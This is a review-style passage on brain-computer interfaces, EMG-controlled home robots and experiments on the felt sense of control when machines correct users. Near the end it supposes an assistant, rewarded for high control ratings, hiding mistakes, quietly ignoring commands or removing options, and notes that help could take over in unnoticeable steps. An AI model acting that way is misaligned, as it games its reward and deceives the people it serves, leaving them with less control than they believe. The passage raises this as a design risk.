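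He gained cursor control of his own computer on day 358 and then used it for an average of 121 minutes a day. At the 2.90 bits per second he reached in the grid test, he could make about 2,800 correct selections in that time, though he must have spent much of it reading. He reported sending 20 to 30 short messages a day and two or three longer ones, joining video calls, and managing his shopping and finances. In the blog post *Living life through a brain-computer interface* (Harrell and Card), he writes that he can do "everything a normal computer user does, just slower". According to the paper, he kept a full-time job, while he writes that he now consults part time.

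Harrell also had an eye tracker, which let him press a button by looking at it for half a second to a second. In the grid test with squares about 4.5 cm wide, he scored 2.59 bits per second with his eyes and 1.67 with the neural cursor. With 2 cm squares, he scored 0.80 with his eyes and 2.90 with the neural cursor. The neural score on the large squares came from older cursor settings, so the gap there may now be smaller. At home he mostly used his eyes for the large buttons of the implant's own interface and the neural cursor for his computer. An assistant that measured only one of the two would underestimate what he could do.

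The implant's signals stayed fairly stable. After 19 months, more than 90% of the electrodes on each of the four arrays could still pick up nerve activity, and the pattern of activity during speech had changed little on three of the arrays. The fourth responded only weakly to speech. But the decoders needed updating to keep performance steady. The speech decoder retrained itself in the background on sentences that Harrell had marked as correct. The cursor decoder did not retrain itself, so he ran a short calibration exercise whenever his control got worse. Calibration took about 17 minutes a day in total until a new decoder cut it to about nine.

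### Errors that Harrell could fix

The decoder got 53.3% of his sentences exactly right. He corrected another 12.9% on screen and rated 26.1% as mostly correct, which by his own rule meant that at least two-thirds of the words were right. His success rate was therefore 53% if only perfect first attempts count, 66% if corrected sentences also count, and 92% if mostly correct sentences count too.

When the user corrected a sentence, on average he changed 1.33 of its 10.5 words. In the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, he estimates that when he opens the correction screen, he gets the sentence completely right 30% to 40% of the time.

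In daily use, Harrell chose to mouth words rather than try to make sound, although mouthing was less accurate. In tests where he repeated set sentences, he reached over 99% accuracy at 31 words a minute when he tried to make sound, and 96.5% at 50 words a minute when he only mouthed the words. If errors are independent, a ten-word sentence comes out perfect about 90% of the time with the first method and 70% with the second. According to the researchers' replies in the peer-review file of *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, he chose mouthing because it tired him less and he could correct the mistakes.

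Harrell's retries can look like failures in the record. He thinks that most of the sentences he marked as completely wrong came from repeated attempts to get one exact word. If each attempt at a word worked half the time, he would get the word within four attempts 94% of the time, but the logged success rate would be 50%. If the decoder kept getting the same word wrong, repeating it wouldn't help, but he could spell it out or use an on-screen keyboard.

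The interface also let him catch errors before they had consequences. Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues (2026) developed it with him over 22 months, as they describe in *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface*. The decoded sentence appears on his screen, and he can then play it aloud or type it into his computer. A later update pauses the computer cursor whenever he looks at the implant's screen, so that it can't drift or click by accident.

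With the newer speech decoder, a finished sentence took a median of 1.8 seconds to appear in its final form, and a sentence of 20 words or more took about five seconds. Three or four times a week he turned off the step for rating each sentence, sometimes because he needed to speak quickly in an emergency.

When Harrell dozed off with the decoder running, it sometimes produced sentences he hadn't tried to say. The researchers labeled about 2.6% of the sentences they checked "tired or asleep", although their only evidence was that the eye tracker had lost his gaze for two minutes or more.

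### A robot controlled by muscle signals

Mistakes with a robot can be harder to undo than mistakes in a text. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested a wheeled robot with one arm in the home of a 39-year-old man who had been paralysed for 19 years by a spinal cord injury in the neck. A second man with a similar injury supplied muscle recordings but didn't take part in the home study.

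The user wore a sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm. When he tried to move a wrist, the electrodes picked up the remaining muscle activity, even if little or no movement was visible. Software then matched this activity to one of a few gestures. The robot moved only if at least 6 of the last 11 readings agreed, which delayed each command by about a quarter to half a second. This filter and some smoothing cut false commands from 4.2% to 0.1% on the left hand and from 8.3% to 0.5% on the right.

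During the first five days, the software recognised five gestures well on the left hand but not on the right, where its average precision was 77%. Yang and colleagues cut the right hand's gestures to three for the last seven days, and accuracy there averaged 98%. As with the menu of nine cursor commands, having fewer commands made each one more dependable.

The signals also changed from day to day as the sleeve shifted and the skin's contact with the electrodes varied. On one day, software trained only on the other days recognised 56% of the right hand's gestures, compared with 99% for software trained that morning or later the same day. An assistant's noise model could therefore be badly wrong a week after it was fitted.

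The man performed eight tasks in the final week, after practising others in the first. He drank from a cup, put a lid on it, wiped a table, wiped his face, scratched his shoulder, fetched a towel and a can from the kitchen, and photographed his aquarium. The researchers chose most of the tasks, but the aquarium photograph was his idea. Tasks took between 124 and 754 seconds. Previous home trials of robots for people with quadriplegia reported a similar range, from 151 to 990 seconds.

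Yang and colleagues added two kinds of help during the final week. In the first, the participant named an object aloud and the robot helped line up its arm with the object. In the second, he named a room and the robot followed a planned route there, but only while he kept signalling it to move. He could reverse or turn against the route at any time.

The help made the largest difference when the robot was out of sight. Fetching the can took 738 seconds in one attempt without help and an average of 517 seconds over two attempts with both kinds of help. The standard deviation of his times for drinking from the cup was 2.3 times as high without help as with it. Some of this difference may come from learning, because the unaided attempts covered the whole week and the assisted ones covered at most the last four days.

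Help made less difference for nearby objects. When the man could see the object directly and on the robot's cameras, he was sometimes as fast without help. One attempt at putting the lid on the cup took 75 seconds longer with help than without it, partly because the software mistook the cup for the lid. He later learned to place objects where the camera could see them and to use more specific names, such as "energy drink" instead of "can".

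He also got faster at the cup task without help, by about 33 seconds a day, so a measurement from the first day would have underestimated his control by the end of the week. After a night without sleep, he appeared to miss several cues during the recording session.

One steering error brought the robot's arm and wrist into contact with the user's torso. He wasn't hurt, because the robot is light and its motors stop when they meet resistance. A researcher was also standing by to switch it off.

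### Why a short horizon misses these options

A slow and unreliable device can still give someone a wide range of options if they can undo mistakes. Harrell hit the intended square about 93% of the time in the grid tests. Suppose he has to make 20 selections in a row to fill in a form, and each wrong selection needs one correct press of a delete button. The chance of finishing correctly depends on how many of the wrong selections he can undo:

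| Wrong selections he can undo | Chance of finishing all 20 correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Half | 46% |
| Nine in ten | 85% |
| All | 100%, given enough time |

If he can undo every mistake, he needs about 23 selections on average and takes just under a minute. His precision is the same in every row, so adding an undo button can give him far more control without a better decoder.

An assistant that looks only a few seconds ahead would underestimate how much control a person has. Harrell makes one correct selection every 2.6 seconds, so an assistant with a two-second horizon would conclude that he usually can't select anything. Yang and colleagues' robot can drive about five metres in ten seconds, but even the quickest task took two minutes. An assistant with a ten-second horizon would therefore register changes in the robot's position but none of the results the user cared about.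 It would also miss most of the value of corrections, because they come after the mistakes.

Discounting has a similar effect. If the discount γ in goal-attainment power is 0.99 per second, fetching the can in 517 seconds counts for 0.6% of its full value, so the assistant would treat the option as almost worthless. To keep 95% of the value, γ would have to be about 0.9999. The right γ depends on how long the person is willing to spend, and these two men were willing to spend minutes on tasks that take other people seconds.

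A long time horizon can also be wrong. In a conversation, a perfect sentence may be useless if it arrives after the subject has changed. An assistant therefore needs a separate time limit for each kind of task, and should count only the retries that fit within it.

### What two users can't show

Each study followed one man at home, without a control group. Both men were motivated volunteers, and Harrell had brain surgery to join his trial. The research team checked in with him twice a week and built features at his request, which most users of a commercial device wouldn't get. He also kept good control of his eyes, which many people lose in late-stage ALS.

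The equipment changed while the men were learning to use it, so neither study can separate the effects of practice from those of better technology. For Harrell, fixing a software bug on day 412 raised accuracy immediately. In the robot study, the help was available only in the last few days, and some comparisons are based on one or two attempts.

The accuracy figures for Harrell's everyday speech come from his own ratings, because only he knew what he had meant to say. He thinks he pressed the wrong rating on fewer than 1% of sentences, but the researchers couldn't check this. They also had no data from the times when he used a privacy mode.

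Records of daily use also don't show why someone never tried a task. It might have been impossible with the device, or the person might not have wanted to do it. An assistant would have to ask them, or let them try it safely, before concluding that they can't do it.

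## Experiments on felt control when a machine corrects the person

Psychologists call the feeling of causing an action and its effects the sense of agency. A machine that corrects someone's movements can increase their measurable control while weakening this feeling, or do the reverse.

### Predicted and actual feedback

According to the comparator model, the brain predicts what the person will see and feel whenever it sends a motor command, and compares this prediction with the actual feedback. A match produces a sense of agency and a mismatch weakens it. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, add that the feeling disappears if the mismatch exceeds a threshold.

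This account predicts that the effect of a machine silently correcting an imprecise movement depends on where the error arises. Suppose someone aims at the centre of a target and lands 1 cm to the right. If their muscles added the error after the brain had sent the command, they expected to land at the centre. When the machine moves the cursor there, the feedback matches the prediction, so they should feel more in control. If the command itself was wrong, they expected to land 1 cm to the right, and the same correction creates a mismatch.

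Most movements contain both kinds of error. Let e be the error in the command and n the error added afterwards, with variances E and N. If the machine knows the target and removes a fraction a of the total error, the result differs from the prediction by (1 − a)n − ae. If the two errors are independent, the variance of that difference is

mismatch variance = (1 − a)²N + a²E

If the standard deviation is 0.8 cm for n and 0.6 cm for e, the typical mismatch is 0.8 cm with no help, 0.48 cm when the machine removes 64% of the error, and 0.6 cm when it removes all of it. Felt control should therefore peak at partial help. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the peak should come at 36%, and full correction should give less felt control than no help. This calculation covers only what the person sees. Someone who can feel where their hand went may also notice that the cursor didn't follow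 it.

### Inferring control from success

On another account, people infer that they were in control because they reached the goal. This predicts that any correction that improves the result will raise felt control, even if it overrides a command the person meant to give.

Both processes may operate at once. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review, describes the theory that people weigh several cues by how reliable each one is. For example, if the comparison of feedback has an error with a standard deviation of 1 and the evidence from success has one of 2, weights proportional to 1 divided by the variance are 80% for feedback and 20% for success. If a delay in the device tripled the standard deviation for feedback, the weights would become 31% for feedback and 69% for success.

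### Ratings and estimates of time

Most studies simply ask people. After each attempt, they rate how much control they felt on a scale, or answer yes or no.

Intentional binding is an indirect measure of felt control. When people press a button that causes a beep, they tend to judge the two events to be closer together in time than they were. In one method, they watch a small clock whose hand goes round every 2.56 seconds and report where the hand was when they pressed the button or heard the beep. Researchers compare these reports with those from trials in which the press or the beep happens alone. In the other method, people estimate the interval in milliseconds.

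*I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) used the clock method with 18 people. The action and the beep seemed 43 milliseconds closer together when people pressed a button, and 109 milliseconds closer when they tapped their own arm. Coyle and colleagues concluded that tapping the skin gives a stronger sense of agency.

That conclusion depends on binding being a measure of agency. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* reports that, in the original experiments, the interval between a movement and its effect seemed longer when a magnetic pulse to the brain triggered the movement. It also cites evidence that the interval no longer seems shortened when people believe that the action didn't cause the effect. This second finding could be explained equally well if the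 brain perceives any two events it treats as cause and effect as closer in time.

Several later experiments favour that explanation. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to match what people saw with and without an intentional action, and found the same amount of binding in both cases. In *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024), Kong, Aberkane and colleagues found that people's interval estimates were no shorter after voluntary movements than after passive ones, though both were shorter than after an external signal. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), a virtual-reality study with 34 people, passive movements shortened the perceived interval more than active ones at delays of 400 and 600 milliseconds.

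Another problem with the clock is that shifts of attention can change the times people report. Cao (2024) showed this effect and reproduced it with a model based on those shifts.

Binding is an especially poor measure of one person's felt control. In the two datasets analysed in *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, 15 of 35 people and 11 of 20 had an average shift in the wrong direction for either the action or its effect. Binding also fell as people learned a task in *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, although people who perform better usually rate their control higher.

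Ratings are therefore the better evidence of what a person believes about their own control. They come after the event, so the outcome can influence them.

### Increasing the help

Coyle and colleagues' second experiment tested a mouse pointer that moved towards the nearest target as if by gravity. Twenty-four people chose one of two targets, 810 pixels to the left and right of the centre, and clicked on it as quickly and accurately as they could. A beep followed 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds later, and they estimated the delay.

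| Help from the computer | Average error in the estimated delay |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | +9.9 ms |
| High | +4.5 ms |

A negative error means that the delay seemed shorter than it was, which Coyle and colleagues interpret as a stronger sense of agency. Only the step from mild to medium help was significant. They suggest that a computer may be able to help up to a point without reducing the sense of agency. People's comments indicated that they noticed even the mild help.

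The evidence for such a point is weak. The differences are small compared with the variation between people (standard deviations of 71 to 86 milliseconds). The estimates also concern the delay between the click and the beep, which the help didn't affect. And the computer was very unlikely to pick the wrong target, so the experiment can't show how a wrong guess affects felt control.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 participants use a joystick to move a robot arm to a small can at assistance levels of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The joystick always set the arm's speed, and the assistance changed only its direction. After each grasp, participants rated four statements, including one about whether they felt they were controlling the arm.

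All four ratings fell as the level rose. They seemed to fall mainly in the middle of the range, and differed less among the lowest levels or among the highest. This resembles the pattern in the mouse experiment, and the ratings don't depend on judgements of time.

Participants felt more in control when the arm took a longer path (r = 0.52). The assistance level changed both path length and felt control, so this correlation doesn't show that an efficient path feels worse. At high assistance levels, some grasps followed nearly the shortest path and still got control ratings above neutral.

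Most participants could tell two levels apart when they differed by 0.2, but not when they differed by 0.1. An assistant could therefore take over in small steps, each too small for the person to notice.

In a second part of the study, participants set the level themselves with a dial. In 54% of 192 attempts the average level was at or near 0.5, in 20% it was near 1, and in 5% it was 0. But the dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of attempts nobody moved it after starting, so these figures may reflect the default more than what people want.

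### Ignored commands and lucky results

Wen and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other. Seventeen students steered a dot that moved across a screen at a constant speed. Each press of the left or right key turned the dot by 10 degrees, and the students tried to get it into a square in one corner as fast as possible. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds.

In half of the trials, the computer carried out every command. In the other half, whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the target, the computer ignored commands that would turn it away. It ignored 31.5% of all key presses at the shortest delay, 43.5% at the middle one and 50.4% at the longest.

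The ignored presses were errors in the command, so the comparator model predicts that people would feel less in control. Instead, with delays of 400 and 700 milliseconds, they finished faster with the help and rated their control significantly higher. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the help did not significantly change their times or ratings. Only one participant noticed that the dot often failed to respond.

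People still rated their control lower with help and a 400-millisecond feedback delay than without help and a 100-millisecond delay, even though they performed about as well or better. This fits the idea that people use both feedback and success to judge their control, and rely more on success when the feedback is hard to interpret.

The machine's help didn't give people more choice. Someone who changed their mind on the way to the target couldn't have turned the dot towards another corner. The participants had only one goal, so they had no reason to try this and find out.

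Success can raise ratings of control even when it is a matter of luck. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) had people steer a dot around obstacles to a square that switched unpredictably between white and blue. A trial succeeded if the square was white when the dot arrived. People rated their control higher after successes than after failures, although their steering had been almost identical.

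The difference between these results and those with the robot arm probably has several causes. The robot's help was visible, since the arm moved in a direction that the person hadn't pushed. The students steering the dot were also trying to be fast, and when the delay was long they did much worse without help. Whether people knew about the help isn't enough to explain the difference, though. Collier and colleagues cite four studies in which more automation improved the sense of agency, and in one of them, by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura, people took credit for the improvement even when they knew about the help.

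### A cursor and a hand controlled by brain signals

With a brain-computer interface, researchers can change the result of a command without the person feeling any movement of their body. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, trained 15 people to move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping one hand, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity.

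In the first of two studies, people said they were controlling the cursor in 84% of trials when it followed the decoded command without added delay. A delay of 3.75 seconds lowered this to 58%. When the software reversed the cursor's direction, the figure was between 20% and 34%.

In another condition, the cursor moved at random, so people had no control over it. They still said they were controlling it in 39% of trials on average, with large differences between people. Their answers depended on how often the cursor happened to move the way they intended. When it did so about 65% of the time, they said they were controlling it in half of the trials. The software decoded their intentions about equally well in every condition, so the quality of their signals doesn't explain their answers.

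In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) worked with a man with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) who had used a brain implant for two years. Software decoded which of four hand movements he was attempting, and electrical stimulation made his forearm muscles perform it. In half the trials, the system produced the opposite movement, such as closing the hand when he had tried to open it. The researchers asked each time whether he had felt in control.

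| What the man saw and felt | Trials in which he felt in control |
|---|---|
| Saw the right movement, on a virtual arm | 93.8% |
| Saw the opposite movement | 5.2% |
| Felt the right movement, without seeing it | 97.5% |
| Felt the opposite movement | 8.8% |
| Felt the right movement but saw the opposite | 68.9% |
| Saw the right movement but felt the opposite | 52.2% |

When feeling and sight disagreed, feeling counted for more. Someone whose device gives them nothing to feel may have only the cursor on the screen as a cue. Martín Muñoz, Berberich and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency* that assistive devices should therefore supply artificial sensations.

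The feedback also changed how well the interface worked. After the stimulation began, activity in the man's motor cortex matched the movement his hand was making more closely than the one he had intended. The decoder's signal for the intended movement was therefore stronger when he felt the right movement. It was also stronger in trials where he felt in control, and in one of the two mixed conditions this held even though the feedback was the same. The clearer signal may have caused the feeling of control, or the reverse. The results come from one highly trained man, and Serino and colleagues warn against generalising from them.

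### Giving an instruction and letting the machine act

Someone who tells a software agent to do a task doesn't control the movements. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied a simple version of this with a game. A participant pressed a key, the computer said "left" or "right" aloud, and a character moved that way to win or lose 10 points. In one condition, the participant chose the direction with the left and right arrow keys. In the other, the participant pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

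To the 47 people tested, the interval between the key press and the computer's voice seemed about 42 milliseconds shorter than the statistical model predicted, but the interval between the voice and the ghost's movement didn't. It made no difference which keys people had used. But when asked whether they had caused the movement, most people who had chosen the direction said yes, and most who had pressed the space bar said no.

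Didion and colleagues conclude that people lack an immediate feeling of agency over the outcome of an instruction but can judge themselves to be its cause. The ratings support the claim about judgement better than the time estimates support the claim about immediate feeling. The second interval started with the computer's voice, so it did not test whether people linked their own key press to the ghost's movement. The shortening is also relative, because Didion and colleagues analysed what was left after removing the average effect of interval length. If one interval came out below zero, the other had to come out above it.

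The ratings are also evidence that success doesn't fully explain felt control. People who pressed the space bar and won points still said that they hadn't caused the movement, probably because they knew that the key couldn't choose a direction.

### When measured and felt control differ

These experiments provide an example of each combination of measured and felt control:

| | Feels in control | Doesn't feel in control |
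|---|---|---|
| **Can choose the outcome** | An arrow key sets the ghost's direction | Medium help carries the mouse pointer to the target the person chose |
| **Can't choose the outcome** | A cursor moving at random happens to go the intended way | The space bar moves the ghost in a random direction |

The example at the top right is the least certain because it relies on estimates of time. In the robot-arm study by Javdani and colleagues, a milder case that used ratings, people were faster with the newer system but felt more in control with the older one.

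People who feel in control of what the machine does may overestimate what they can do without it. A driver who thinks they are keeping the car in its lane, when software is doing it, will be poorly prepared when the software switches off. A test won't reveal this problem if it only asks for the result the machine would produce anyway. Suppose a device always takes the cursor to target A. A person who wants A succeeds every time and may feel in full control, but they have 0 bits of control over where the cursor goes. An assistant can detect this by asking them to aim at B.

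People who feel less in control when a machine helps them effectively may be right. At an assistance level of 1, Collier and colleagues' robot went straight to the can whichever way the person pushed the joystick, and the person could only stop it or change its speed. The path improved but ratings of control fell, and the ratings reflected the person's options more accurately than the path did. The remedy in such a case is to restore the lost options, for example by letting the person redirect the arm.

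If a person feels less in control but still has every option, better feedback may solve the problem. The mouse users could still pick either target, so showing them which one the computer had inferred might have restored some of their feeling of control. The experiment did not test this.

### Whether an estimate of control should include the feeling

One argument for including felt control is that a weak sense of agency may lead people to misuse or abandon an assistive device, as Collier and colleagues warn. They describe a study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks, either steering it themselves or letting it work alone. Steering took significantly more effort, but by the end the people who steered were more satisfied on average.

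How often a person uses a device can matter more than how much control it gives them. A device that gives 3 bits of control averages 0.6 bits a day if the person uses it one day in five. A device that gives 2 bits averages 1.8 if they use it nine days in ten.

Felt control also matters for responsibility. Didion and colleagues argue that designers who want people to take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions should encourage them to reflect on what they asked for. Someone who doesn't regard a result as their own may not check it. People may also never try an option they don't believe they control.

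However, a machine can raise a person's feeling of control without giving them more options. Luck did so in the experiment with the white and blue square, and so did a cursor that moved at random. Coyle and colleagues mention that people bet more when they start the gamble themselves, though the odds are the same. An assistant rewarded for high ratings could hide mistakes, announce successes or quietly ignore commands. It could also remove options the person hadn't tried lately, since a person who doesn't notice the loss won't feel less in control.

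The case against adding felt control to measured control is stronger, because the estimate can include the benefits of felt control in other ways. An assistant can measure how often people use a device and test whether they know which results they caused. Felt control is still useful as a separate figure. If it falls while measured control stays the same, the measure may have missed an option that the person cares about. If two settings give the same measured control, the assistant can pick the one that feels better.

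Asking for a rating of control after every movement would be tiresome, so Collier and colleagues propose that the robot instead continuously calculate the angle between the person's command and the one it carries out. For example, with an assistance level of 0.5, the angle is 20 degrees if the person and the machine push equally hard in directions 40 degrees apart. In their study, larger angles went with lower ratings.

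The angle between a person's joystick push and the robot arm's movement could be a misleading substitute for felt control if the person has a tremor. If their pushes miss the intended direction by 20 degrees on average, an assistant that corrected every push perfectly would show an average disagreement of 20 degrees, even though the arm went exactly where they wanted. An assistant that kept this angle small would pass the tremor through to the arm. It would do better to measure the angle from its best estimate of the intended command, which requires an accurate model of that person's motor noise.
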